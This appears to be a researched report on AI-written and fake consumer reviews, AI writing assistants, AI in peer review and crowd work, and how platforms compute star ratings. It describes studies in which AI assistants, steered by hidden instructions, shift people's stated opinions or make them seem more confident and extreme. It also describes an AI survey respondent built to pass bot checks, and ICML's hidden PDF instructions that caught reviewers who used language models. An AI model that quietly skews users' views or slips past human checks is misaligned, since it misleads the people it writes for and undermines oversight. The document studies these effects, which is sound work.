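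### Correcting for detector error

A prevalence estimate is an estimate of the share of reviews that are fake or machine-written, as opposed to a verdict on any one of them. The share that a detector flags is a poor prevalence estimate on its own, because it includes human reviews that the detector flagged by mistake and leaves out machine-written reviews that it missed. Let p be the true machine-written share, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The flagged share q is then

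q = sp + f(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector that catches 90% of machine-written reviews flags 4% of a site's reviews, or 400 in every 10,000. How many of those 400 are machine-written depends heavily on the detector's false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Estimated machine-written share | Machine-written reviews among the 400 flagged |
|---|---|---|
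| 0% | 4.4% | 400 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 303 |
| 3% | 1.1% | 103 |
| 4% | 0% | 0 |

At a false-positive rate of 3%, people wrote about three-quarters of the flagged reviews. The corrected total may still be a reasonable estimate for the site, but a flag would be weak evidence against any particular reviewer. Accounting for machine-written reviews that the detector missed raises the estimate. If the false-positive rate were 1% and the detector caught only 45% of machine-written reviews, the true share would be 6.8%.

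Knight and colleagues ran the detector ZeroGPT on 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera, photo and video products. It flagged about 1.5% of the Yelp reviews and 3% of the Amazon reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Very few of those reviews can be machine-written, so these figures are roughly the detector's false positive rates. After the release, the share flagged on Yelp peaked at 3.5% in early 2023 and was about 2.3% that July, while the share flagged on Amazon rose to about 6%.

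If ZeroGPT's flags on reviews from before ChatGPT were all mistakes and it caught 90% of machine-written reviews, the corrected shares for mid-2023 are about 0.9% on Yelp and 3.4% on Amazon. If it caught only half, they are about 1.6% and 6.4%. Knight and colleagues did not measure ZeroGPT's sensitivity, so these figures only illustrate the range. They also note that some reviewers may have used language models before ChatGPT, in which case the false-positive rate was lower than it looks.

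A single correction for detector error may not suit every kind of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied web pages in general and let the detectors' error rates vary with language, text length and type of site. They estimated false positives from pages dating from before 2022 and sensitivity from labeled test collections, and carried the uncertainty about both into the final result. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

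Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used the same web archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors, but reported a lower figure, 10% for English-language pages in July 2026. Language does not explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. But Pew did not correct the flagged share, and the two teams selected and weighted pages differently. If such choices can more than double an estimate for the web, small differences between estimates for reviews deserve little weight.

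### Estimates for consumer reviews

Academic estimates of machine-written reviews mostly date from 2023, and the newer figures come from companies with detection software to promote. The detector company Pangram published *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025), and its competitor Originality.ai published *28.6% of Canadian Car Dealership Reviews are Likely AI in 2025* (Lambert). A third figure comes from the Transparency Company, which uses software to find fake reviews and describes itself as a watchdog. The official figure in the table comes from a 2023 study for the British government, which Meng and colleagues cite, and covers all fake reviews, whether people or machines wrote them.

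| Reviews and date | Estimate | Type of source | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp restaurants, 2023 study | Up to 8.5% machine-written | Academic | Gambetti and Han |
| Yelp restaurants in San Francisco, July 2023 | 2.3% flagged, about 0.9% after correction | Academic | Knight and colleagues |
| Amazon camera products, 2023 | 6% flagged, about 3.4% after correction | Academic | Knight and colleagues |
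| Products on third-party shopping platforms, 2023 | At least 10% fake, by people or machines | Official | Meng and colleagues |
| Home, legal and medical services, 2024 | 3.2% partly or entirely machine-written | Company | ABC News |
| Amazon best-sellers, July 2025 | 3% flagged | Company | Spero |
| Canadian car dealerships, 2025 | 28.6% flagged | Company | Lambert |

The corrected figures in the table assume a sensitivity of 90%. Most estimates of the machine-written share are in the low single digits, but the 2025 estimate for car dealerships is 28.6%. It is based on only some of the slightly more than 2,000 reviews collected, which covered 100 dealerships and were posted between 2020 and 2025. More importantly, Lambert included only reviews of at least 100 words. In Meng and colleagues' sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews, just 10% exceeded 60 words. If people use chatbots mainly for long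 reviews, the machine-written share of all dealership reviews could be far lower. Across the whole period, the flagged share was 14.8%, ranging from 6.2% in Quebec City to 20.4% in Edmonton.

Pangram has an obvious interest in finding AI text, but its 3% figure is more credible because Jabarian and Imas found that its detector made very few errors on reviews. The company flagged 909 of 30,000 reviews, all taken from the first page of reviews for 500 best-selling products. Spero told ABC News that some AI-generated reviews on Amazon had risen to the top because they were detailed and seemed well thought out, so the share could be lower among reviews that few people see.

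Another widely repeated figure, that 14% of reviews are fake, comes from The Transparency Company's analysis of 73 million reviews. It includes suspected fakes written by people as well as machines. The company was highly confident that 2.3 million of the reviews, or 3.2%, were partly or entirely AI-generated. Even if all of those were fake, machine-written reviews would make up less than a quarter of its suspected fakes.

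Estimates from 2023 probably understate how many people now write with a chatbot. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of web pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. Reviews may not follow the same trend as the web as a whole.

Researchers also disagree about whether machine-written reviews raise or lower ratings. Spero found that 74% of the flagged Amazon reviews gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others. In Gambetti and Han's data, suspected machine-written reviews averaged 0.43 stars higher than human ones. Knight and colleagues found similar distributions of star ratings in flagged and unflagged reviews, which does not suggest large numbers of purely promotional reviews. Lerman and colleagues' results from Trustpilot point towards more negative reviews. The effect may well differ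 between platforms, since each has its own filters and seller incentives.

### Why machine-written does not mean fake

Detectors examine a review's wording, which cannot show whether the reviewer used the product. Some non-native English speakers told ABC News that they use AI to make the language of their reviews accurate. Amazon and Trustpilot said in 2024 that they would allow AI-assisted reviews that reflect a genuine experience, while Yelp required reviewers to write their own text. An AI-assisted review could therefore break Yelp's rules even if it describes a genuine experience and would be allowed on the other two sites.

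Detectors often flag human writing that an AI model has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which people must have written. Neither detector flagged any of the originals, but after an AI model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the shares after editing were 80% and 49%, though some of those abstracts may already have contained AI text. An earlier study, *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), found that after "extremely minor" edits by a small model, Pangram flagged 43% of human texts and GPTZero 65%.

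Neither study used product reviews, but both show a weakness in the correction for detector error. A false-positive rate from unedited human text doesn't measure how often a detector flags human text that a chatbot has tidied up. As more customers use AI to correct their spelling, the flagged share could rise even if the number of fake reviews doesn't.

Purchase records help only partly, since a seller can pay someone to buy and praise a product. Of the Amazon reviews that Pangram flagged, 93% carried the verified-purchase label. Spero takes this as a sign that shoppers can no longer rely on the label, but it could also mean that many real buyers asked a chatbot for help. Investigators would need to know more about the accounts behind the reviews, and Amazon says outside researchers lack the "data signals that indicate patterns of abuse".

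## Machine opinions under a person's name: assisted reviews, peer review and paid raters

Neither purchase records nor detectors can show whether a real customer's opinion came from a language model. The best evidence comes from experiments that compare people's own writing with what they post with a model's help, and from scientific peer review, where organizers know who the reviewers are and keep every score.

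### What drafting tools ask for and what they add

The lightest tools only suggest what to write about. In April 2023 Yelp added AI guidance to its restaurant review form. It shows the keywords "Food", "Service" and "Ambiance" and ticks each one off when the reviewer has covered it. Wang, Liang and Wei (2025) studied its effect in *AI in the Pen*, using about 1.56 million reviews of 46,190 restaurants in seven US cities, from 2022 and 2023. Reviews became about 4.8% longer and said more about service and ambiance, which diners had covered less. The number of reviews fell by about 2.5%, and reviews received 3.7% fewer "helpful" votes. The findings held when the researchers instead compared Yelp reviews with Google reviews of the same restaurants, since the guidance did not affect Google reviews.

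Diners who use Yelp's tool still judge the restaurant themselves, but someone who would have written only about the noodles may now also comment on the decor. A count of what diners mention therefore partly reflects Yelp's checklist.

Bazaarvoice, which supplies review software to retailers, offers a similar tool that suggests topics for each product. The company's *5 HarmonyAI-powered features to boost review engagement and collection* (2024) reports a 5% increase in review length. In Agile Brand Guide's *Bazaarvoice Research Finds Consumers Are Using AI to Help Edit Reviews*, the company's marketing chief says the tool "doesn't write anything for the shopper". Bazaarvoice also lets shoppers speak their reviews and edit the software's transcript before submitting it.

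Other tools write the review. EmbedMyReviews, whose software collects reviews for businesses, has customers answer a few questions in a chat-like window. A model turns the answers into a draft that the customer can edit and post. The company says this is "not about inventing experiences", but it also advertises "review gating", which sends happy customers to public review sites and unhappy ones, who get no help with writing, to a private feedback form.

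Selective help can distort a rating even if every draft is faithful. Suppose a business has 600 happy and 400 unhappy customers, and 10% of each group post a review. Then 60 out of 100 reviews are positive. If drafting help doubles the posting rate of the happy customers alone, 120 out of 160 reviews are positive, or 75%. If all the complaints also go to the private form instead of being posted, 100% of the public reviews are positive.

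Some tools need even less from the reviewer. Since April 2026, Google Maps has used the Gemini model to suggest captions when people share photos of places (The Next Web, *Google Maps uses Gemini to write captions for your photos*, 2026). G2, a review site for business software, announced in June 2025 that it was testing reviews drafted from recordings of customers' calls with vendors. The tool fills in the "subjective sections" and the customer then approves the draft. Peerbound's *When Buyers Ask AI for the Best Software* advertises a similar service that writes a customer's first draft for G2 "from words they already said". Customers said those words to the company under review, and may well have been more polite than they would be in a review for other buyers.

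| Tool | What the customer enters | What the software adds | What appears in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp's writing guidance | The whole text | Topics to cover | The customer's text |
| Bazaarvoice's spoken reviews | Speech | A transcript | The transcript, with any edits |
| EmbedMyReviews | Answers to a few questions | A full draft | The draft, with any edits |
| Google Maps captions | A photo | A suggested caption | The caption, if the user keeps it |
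| G2's call-based reviews | Approval of a draft based on a recorded call | A pre-filled review, including opinions | The approved review |

Platforms disagree about which of these uses to allow. For reviews submitted from 4 November 2026, G2's *Community Guidelines* let reviewers draft with a chatbot if LinkedIn has verified them, if the seller has put them on a list, or if they submit the review from inside the software. Everyone else may use AI only for jobs such as checking grammar and translating. Reviewers must edit an AI draft to match their own experience, and may not use AI to write on someone else's behalf. The same rules apply on G2's sister sites Capterra, Software Advice and GetApp.

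These conditions establish who the reviewer is but not who formed the opinion. G2 has five labels for reviews, on matters such as payment and proof of use. None is specifically for AI drafting, although one shows how the review was collected.

Tripadvisor bans AI-written reviews and removed 214,000 of them in 2024, according to Hospitality Today's *Trust in travel*. A company representative told NBC DFW that most such reviews are not fake and come from ordinary travelers who want more polished writing. Tripadvisor (2025) defends the removals as a way to avoid a "sea of sameness", so it objects to lost variety as well as fraud.

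### Whether suggestions change the opinion as well as the wording

Arnold and colleagues tested biased writing suggestions on restaurant reviews several years before ChatGPT. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes their finding that people wrote significantly more positive reviews when the predictive text was biased positive, and more negative ones when it was biased negative. The paper also cites evidence that longer suggestions may influence writers more than single words do, which is a concern now that tools offer whole paragraphs.

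Writers may not notice that an assistant is influencing their reviews. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) observed people as they reviewed movies with a biased assistant. Most of those who already agreed with it said afterwards that they had noticed no bias. A writer who hated the movie did notice: "Even if I was putting in negative views, it was coming out positively." A mildly satisfied kettle owner is therefore less likely than an angry one to notice that an assistant is overly enthusiastic.

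These studies concern what people write, which may differ from what they believe. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society in one group's posts and bad for it in the other's.

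The assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would support the view it promoted. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the assistant favorable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction.

Paid participants' rush to finish explains only part of the assistant's effect. The effect was larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but the assistant also affected those who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Few of them recognized the bias. Even when the assistant contradicted their view, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

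A later study, *Reactive Writers* (2026), suggests how this might happen. It found that autocomplete draws writers' attention to particular ideas while they are still deciding what to say. Writers then rework the suggestions in their own tone and add their own experiences, so the result feels like their own thinking. The researchers note that their evidence is not strictly causal.

The effect on beliefs about products may be weaker, because Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias, and someone who has used a kettle for a month has firmer evidence about it than most people have about the effects of social media. The researchers also asked for opinions soon after the writing task, so the study does not show how long the shift lasts.

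An AI assistant can misrepresent people without changing their minds. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults about political proposals. Each writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved.

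Writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. On 100-point scales, readers rated the AI-assisted writers 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 9.6 points more optimistic. They also rated them less angry.

The distortion was smaller when the model had more text to work from. Across 20 such scales, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the numerical rating, 10.2 points when it had the bullet points, and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. If reviews behave similarly, a tool that turns four stars into a paragraph would introduce far more distortion than one that tidies up what the customer wrote.

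The models also made people seem more alike. Writers who sounded unsure in their own words gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained fewer than 3. A shopper reading such reviews would struggle to tell a buyer who loves the kettle from one who has no strong feelings about it.

Simple remedies did not work in follow-up studies. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred, and telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly help. A more elaborate method, which generated several drafts and chose the one predicted to distort the writer's stance least, cut the added extremity by 55%. But writers then preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, so companies that want people to use their tools have little incentive to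 adopt the method.

These results come from political writing with little at stake, and from models that were current in mid-2025. People may check a public review more carefully, or less carefully because they care less about a kettle than about immigration.

Even a slight pull towards the same model limits what a crowd can reveal. Suppose each reviewer posts a verdict that lies a fraction w of the way from their own view to a chatbot's, and that the chatbot's error about this kettle is as large as a typical person's. As reviews accumulate, the personal errors average out, but w times the chatbot's error remains in every review. However many people post, their average is then no more informative than that of

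1 / w²

unaided, independent reviewers. If reviewers move a fifth of the way, the limit is 25, and if they move halfway, it is 4. None of these experiments measured w for product ratings. Reviewers who use different chatbots would raise the limit, though not by much if the chatbots share errors.

### Peer review as a test case

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to assess each other's papers before deciding which to publish. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, has several reviewers assess each paper and makes their reviews and scores public, so outsiders can compare AI-assisted and unaided reviews of the same paper.

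Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of a collection of reviews came from AI without judging any single review. They measured how often words appeared in reviews from before ChatGPT and in model-written reviews, then found the mixture of the two that best matched the new reviews. The calculation is the same as the correction for detector error, except that it uses the presence of a word instead of a detector's flag.

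For example, suppose "commendable" appears in 2% of human reviews and 20% of AI reviews. If it now appears in 3.8% of all reviews, the AI share is (3.8 − 2) / (20 − 2), or 10%. Liang and colleagues combined evidence from many words, which makes the estimate much steadier than one based on a single word.

They applied the method to four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. Between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text appeared to have been substantially modified by AI, beyond spell-checking or small edits. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, in reviews with low self-reported confidence, and among reviewers who were less likely to respond to authors' replies. This suggests that reviewers rely on a model most when they are short of time or unsure of their own judgment, which is also when they are least able to correct the model's output.

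In *The AI Review Lottery*, Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used the detector GPTZero to estimate that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024. At that rate, a paper with four reviews has about an even chance of getting at least one AI-assisted review. The researchers then compared pairs of reviews that gave the same paper different scores, one AI-assisted and the other not. The AI-assisted review gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairs.

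That difference is small, but among similar submissions near the acceptance threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Because the comparison is between reviews of the same paper, better papers can't explain AI users' higher scores. But generous or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, so the model may not have caused the difference.

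Later figures are higher. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that the detector company Pangram had analysed about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, classified 21% as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Help with grammar does not easily explain so many fully generated reviews. The figures do not form a clear trend, though, because Liang and colleagues estimated a share of text, Latona and colleagues a minimum share of assisted reviews, and Pangram a share of reviews that AI wrote entirely.

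Conferences have responded with rules and penalties. ICLR 2026 required reviewers to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for what they submitted. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) went further and divided reviewers between two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organizers hid instructions in the submitted PDFs for any language model to include particular phrases in its review.

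In March 2026 ICML announced that 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban had broken it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. It rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers. The trap catches only people who give the PDF to a chatbot and fail to notice the planted phrases, so the true number of violations was probably higher. But an innocent reviewer is very unlikely to write them by chance, which is the trap's advantage over a detector.

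The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tried an open alternative. For its 2026 conference, every main-track paper that reached full review received one clearly labeled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI review included no score or acceptance recommendation. Biswas and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on technical accuracy and suggestions for research.

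If the AI reviews are that good, some reviewers at other conferences may have improved their reports by copying from a model. But when two such reviewers praise a paper for the same reason, committee members may mistake this for independent confirmation, which AAAI's label helps prevent.

### Paid raters and survey respondents

Companies and researchers also buy human judgment by paying people online to label data, answer surveys or compare texts. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. The researchers estimated, using keystroke records and a purpose-built detector, that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and its task suits chatbots unusually well.

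In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers on Prolific, another recruitment site, used a language model to write summaries. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but more alike than those written without a model.

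People also use language models to answer questions about their own views. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of Prolific participants admitted to using one to help answer open-ended survey questions. Software can now also complete the whole survey. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch bots and careless participants. This result doesn't show how often software completes surveys in practice.

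None of these studies measured how often raters use a chatbot to choose between two options. Clicking on an option takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers have less reason to use a chatbot for it, unless they must first read two long answers.

Those choices are valuable to AI developers as training data. Raters pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains a "reward model" to predict their choices, then trains a chatbot to score well on it. If a rater asks an existing chatbot which answer is better, the rater is selling the developer that chatbot's choice as a human one. The new chatbot then learns to give answers the existing one would pick, and tests that rely on similar raters may not reveal the mistake.

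The effect could also reach product reviews. Röttger and colleagues think the most likely reason writing assistants distort opinions is that developers train them to produce text human raters favor, and raters may like answers that sound confident and upbeat. If raters increasingly pass on models' preferences, developers will find it harder to learn whether people want their reviews to sound that way.

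### Telling help with wording from replacement of judgment

Many customers have a clear opinion but lack the time to write or don't write English well. Without assistance they might post "ok" or nothing at all, which would leave the published reviews to people who write easily. In Röttger and colleagues' study, 52% of the writers who preferred the AI version said they did so because it reflected their opinion better than their own text.

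People can also stay in control when a tool makes changes easy. *From Voice to Value* (2024) describes a field study in which participants spoke their reviews and a language model improved the transcripts. Participants asked the model for further changes to 42 of the 82 reviews. They were mostly satisfied with the results, but this does not show whether readers understood the reviews as the participants intended.

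A model can help with peer review while people still judge the papers. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomized trial, reported in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, in which a model privately pointed out vague or mistaken comments in reviewers' drafts. Reviewers decided how to respond, and 27% of those who received feedback revised their reviews.

This defense is strong for transcription, translation and grammar, where the customer has already supplied the content. Even there, AI assistance has drawbacks. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes one in its title, and it affects the non-native speakers whom assistance is supposed to help. The defense is weak for drafts based on a star rating or a couple of answers, because the model has to invent the reasons. The customer's approval does not settle the matter,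 since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study approved texts that made them seem more extreme, even though they said they would not want AI to do that.

A better test is whether the published verdict depends on the model's leanings. A platform could randomly give some customers an assistant that leans slightly positive and others one that leans slightly negative, as Arnold and colleagues did. If the two groups' ratings or complaints differ, the assistant is supplying part of the judgment. A tool that only corrects wording should produce no difference.

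Platforms could also ask for the star rating and the customer's reasons before showing any draft, and keep both. Independent readers could then guess the rating from the reasons and from the finished review. If they guess 3.4 stars on average from the reasons and 4.1 from the review, the tool has made the customer sound 0.7 stars more positive, even if the customer never changed the rating.

The same records would show where each claim came from. If the posted review omits a complaint from the customer's notes, or adds praise that wasn't in them, the model has replaced part of the customer's judgment, even if the customer clicked "approve".

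## How platforms compute the score

Even when every review reports its author's own opinion, the platform still has to turn hundreds of opinions into one number. It decides which ratings to admit, how much weight to give each, whether to correct any of them, and how to round the result. One formula covers most of the options:

score = (C·m + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)) / (C + Σ wᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of stars in a rating and wᵢ is its weight, which is 0 if the platform leaves the rating out. The term bᵢ corrects for a reviewer who is usually generous or harsh. C is the number of imaginary ratings the platform adds, each worth m stars. With no imaginary ratings, no corrections and a weight of 1 for every rating, the formula gives the plain mean.

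### Small samples and the Bayesian average

The plain mean works badly when there are few ratings. A kettle with five 5-star ratings beats one with 200 ratings that average 4.6, although five happy buyers could easily be luck. A Bayesian average reduces this problem by adding the imaginary ratings, with m usually set to the average for similar products. For n real ratings, the score is

(C·m + sum of ratings) / (C + n)

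The table uses m = 4.0 and C = 20.

| Real ratings | Plain mean | Bayesian average | Weight of the imaginary ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ratings, all fives | 5.00 | 4.20 | 80% |
| 200 ratings averaging 4.6 | 4.60 | 4.55 | 9% |
| 5 ratings, all ones | 1.00 | 3.40 | 80% |

The first two kettles now appear in a more sensible order, but the third still scores 3.4 even though all five of its ratings are one star. Whether that is too cautious depends on how much products differ in quality. In the standard statistical model, the best C is the variance of ratings for a single product divided by the variance in quality between products. If ratings of one kettle have a standard deviation of one star, C = 20 is right only if the standard deviation of quality between kettles is about 0.22 stars. If quality instead has a standard deviation of half a star, C should be 4, and the kettle with five fives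 would score 4.56 and the one with five ones 2.33. The designer's assumption about kettles in general can therefore affect a kettle's score more than its first few ratings do.

The last step is rounding. A site that displays only half stars shows 4.24 as 4 and 4.26 as 4.5, so a difference of 0.02 stars looks like half a star.

### Which ratings count

Suppose 100 buyers rate a kettle, giving it 70 fives, 10 fours, 5 threes, 5 twos and 10 ones. The plain mean is 4.25. If the platform excludes the ones, the mean rises to about 4.61, whereas excluding ten ratings at random would have left it at about 4.25. The higher score is better if the ten ones came from a competitor's fake accounts. If they came from real buyers, it leaves out a tenth of the customers. The missing one-star reviews in the CMA's Autotrader and Feefo case raise the same issue.

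Google has the simplest published rule. According to its *Understand review scores for local places & businesses*, the score is the average of all ratings published for a place, although a new rating can take two weeks to affect it. However, software strongly influences which ratings are included in that average. Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* reports that the company blocked or removed more than 240 million reviews in 2024 for breaking its policies, most of them before anyone saw them.

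Yelp calculates a business's star rating by averaging only the reviews that its software recommends. Yelp says that of the about 22 million reviews people submitted in 2025, the software recommended about 70% and did not recommend 17%. Staff removed 11%, and reviewers withdrew the remaining 2%. Reviews that the software does not recommend appear in a separate section of the business's page, so about one in five of the reviews still on the site does not count toward a star rating.

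Yelp's software uses hundreds of signals about quality, reliability and user activity, and Yelp says no employee can override its decision on an individual review. Yelp presents this as protection against conflicts of interest. It also means no employee can restore a genuine review that the software has misjudged.

Filtering can noticeably change scores. Yelp cites a 2020 study by Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which found that filtering explains why Yelp and Google give different ratings to low-quality businesses. This reflects well on Yelp if the excluded reviews are mostly fake praise. But *Auditing Yelp’s Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal and Pacheco, 2025) found that Yelp's software disproportionately rejects reviews by less-established users, who have fewer friends and reviews on the site. New accounts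 may well be riskier, but they also include many people who review one restaurant and never return. If their opinions differ from those of regular users, the score will reflect the regular users' opinions more.

### Weights for recent reviews and confirmed purchases

Amazon's models give more weight to newer ratings and verified purchases. Amazon's *Behind the scenes* explains that, to label a purchase verified, the company checks both that the reviewer bought the product and that they paid a price available to most Amazon shoppers. This makes it harder for sellers to buy verified praise with private discounts, but it also reduces the weight of honest reviews from people who received such discounts.

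Amazon doesn't publish the weights, and it mentions further criteria for authenticity without listing them, so an outsider couldn't calculate the score even with every rating from the product page.

The travel site Booking.com used to show a simple average of review scores, but in January 2025 it began giving recent reviews more weight, according to Hospitality Net's *Booking.Yeehaw! Riding the Booking.com Ranking Reshuffle Rodeo*. *The weight of a review* works out the new weights from 74,882 reviews of 100 Spanish hotels: the last twelve months count for 85% of the score, the year before for 10%, and the year before that for 5%. Most hotels' scores moved by less than 0.1 points out of 10.

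The change was small because the quality of most hotels stays about the same. For a hotel with the same number of reviews each year, the new method moves the score by 0.1 only if the latest year's average differs from the earlier years' average by about 0.2. If a hotel averaged 8.5 in the first two years and 7.0 in the third, its score would drop much further, from a plain mean of 8.0 to a weighted score of about 7.2. An average that changes too slowly can hide this kind of decline. Which?'s *What went wrong with Booking.com* describes a holiday let in Montenegro with a "pleasant" score of 6.4, although 10 of its last 12 reviewers were furious.

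Recency weights also have a cost, because they reduce the effective number of reviewers. For independent ratings with unequal weights, that number is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If a hotel gets 100 reviews in each of three years, Booking.com's weights make those 300 reviews count as about 136. The new score is therefore noisier than the old one for a hotel that hasn't changed, but the extra noise is probably worth accepting for a hotel with a new owner.

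### Correcting for differences between reviewers

Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, tried to work out a better Yelp score. They give the example of a restaurant that gets 2-star ratings one year and 4-star ratings the next, and another that gets the same ratings in reverse. Both have the same plain mean, but most diners would prefer the improving one.

The researchers modeled each rating as a combination of random noise, the reviewer's usual strictness, the influence of earlier ratings and the restaurant's current quality, which could change over time. They estimated the size of each component from 134,730 ratings of 4,101 Seattle restaurants, posted between 2004 and 2010, and used these estimates to infer each restaurant's quality from its ratings.

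The resulting "adjusted average" corrects each rating for stringency and gives more weight to reviewers whose ratings are less noisy. In simplified form, it changes with each new review as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (corrected rating − old estimate)

A larger K moves the score further towards each new rating. In a plain mean, K = 1/n, so the fiftieth rating moves the score only 2% of the way towards the new rating. The adjusted average keeps K higher because old ratings describe a restaurant that may have changed. At one review per quarter, the researchers' estimates of noise and drift imply that K would level off at about 14%, ignoring any influence of earlier ratings on later ones.

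By the end of the period studied, the adjusted average differed from the plain mean by more than 0.15 stars for 19% to 41% of restaurants. The gap came mostly from changes in quality and a general downward trend in ratings, and less from differences between reviewers. For example, ratings from "elite" reviewers, a status Yelp awards to prolific users, had a noise of 0.93 stars, compared with 0.99 for others. Since the ideal weight is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, an elite rating should count only about 12% more than another reviewer's.

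The range from 19% to 41% is wide because Dai and colleagues couldn't tell why a restaurant's ratings tend to fall over time. The food may get worse, in which case the plain mean is more often too high, or later reviewers may be harsher, in which case it is more often too low. A platform using this method would have to pick an explanation or blend the two, and its choice would affect thousands of scores without appearing in any review.

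Nobody observed the restaurants' true quality either. The adjusted average was more accurate than the plain mean in simulations, but those simulations assumed the same model of how people rate that the adjusted average relies on. It also includes no information about diners who never posted. Because it reacts faster to new reviews, a fake one-star review initially lowers it more than it would a plain mean, but the effect fades sooner.

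The method could still produce more accurate scores, but they would be less like a count of opinions. If three diners who usually give half a star less than average each give a restaurant 3 stars, their corrected ratings average 3.5, although none of them gave more than 3. The corrected score estimates what a typical reviewer would say about the restaurant today. That is useful to someone choosing where to eat, but the score is inferred from the three opinions and doesn't summarize them.

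Readers might accept some of these adjustments. In the researchers' survey of 239 people, 87% wanted recent reviews to count for more, but only 26% wanted extra weight for reviewers with complete profiles. Dai and colleagues also suggest that a site might keep the plain mean because it is transparent and uncontroversial. Yelp sells advertising to restaurants, so people could accuse it of favoring its advertisers if it adjusted restaurants' scores.

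### Sitejabber and the ratings from the checkout page

A plain mean of ratings from real customers can also mislead, if the customers were rating something other than what readers think. In November 2024 the FTC brought a case against Sitejabber, a company that marketed its review platform as AI-enabled and had profile pages for more than 130,000 businesses. According to the FTC's *SiteJabber Complaint*, Sitejabber's paying clients could show customers an automatic survey as soon as those customers ordered. The survey asked them to "rate your overall shopping experience so far" on a five-star scale, before they had received the product.

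Sitejabber published customers' survey answers as reviews of the business and included them in the business's star rating. On the profile page, Sitejabber said the rating showed that "most customers are generally satisfied with their purchases", and Google repeated the claim in its search results. In a presentation to potential clients, Sitejabber said the survey captured customers "at their happiest". The FTC calculated what three clients' scores would have been without the survey ratings.

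| Client | Score shown | Score without checkout ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture shop | 4.72 from 83,153 reviews | 2.19 from 1,443 reviews |
| Window-covering shop | 4.81 from 101,956 reviews | 3.98 from 836 reviews |
| Fashion shop | 4.4 from 27,966 reviews | 3.3 from about 5,200 reviews |

The furniture shop's lower score may be too harsh. Most of its remaining 1,443 reviews were unsolicited, and customers whose sofa arrives broken may be more likely to look for a review site than those whose sofa is fine. But the 81,710 checkout ratings could not correct for this, because they contained no information about the sofas.

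Sitejabber also collected ratings for individual products at checkout by asking customers why they had chosen them. Some clients displayed these ratings on their own websites as product reviews.

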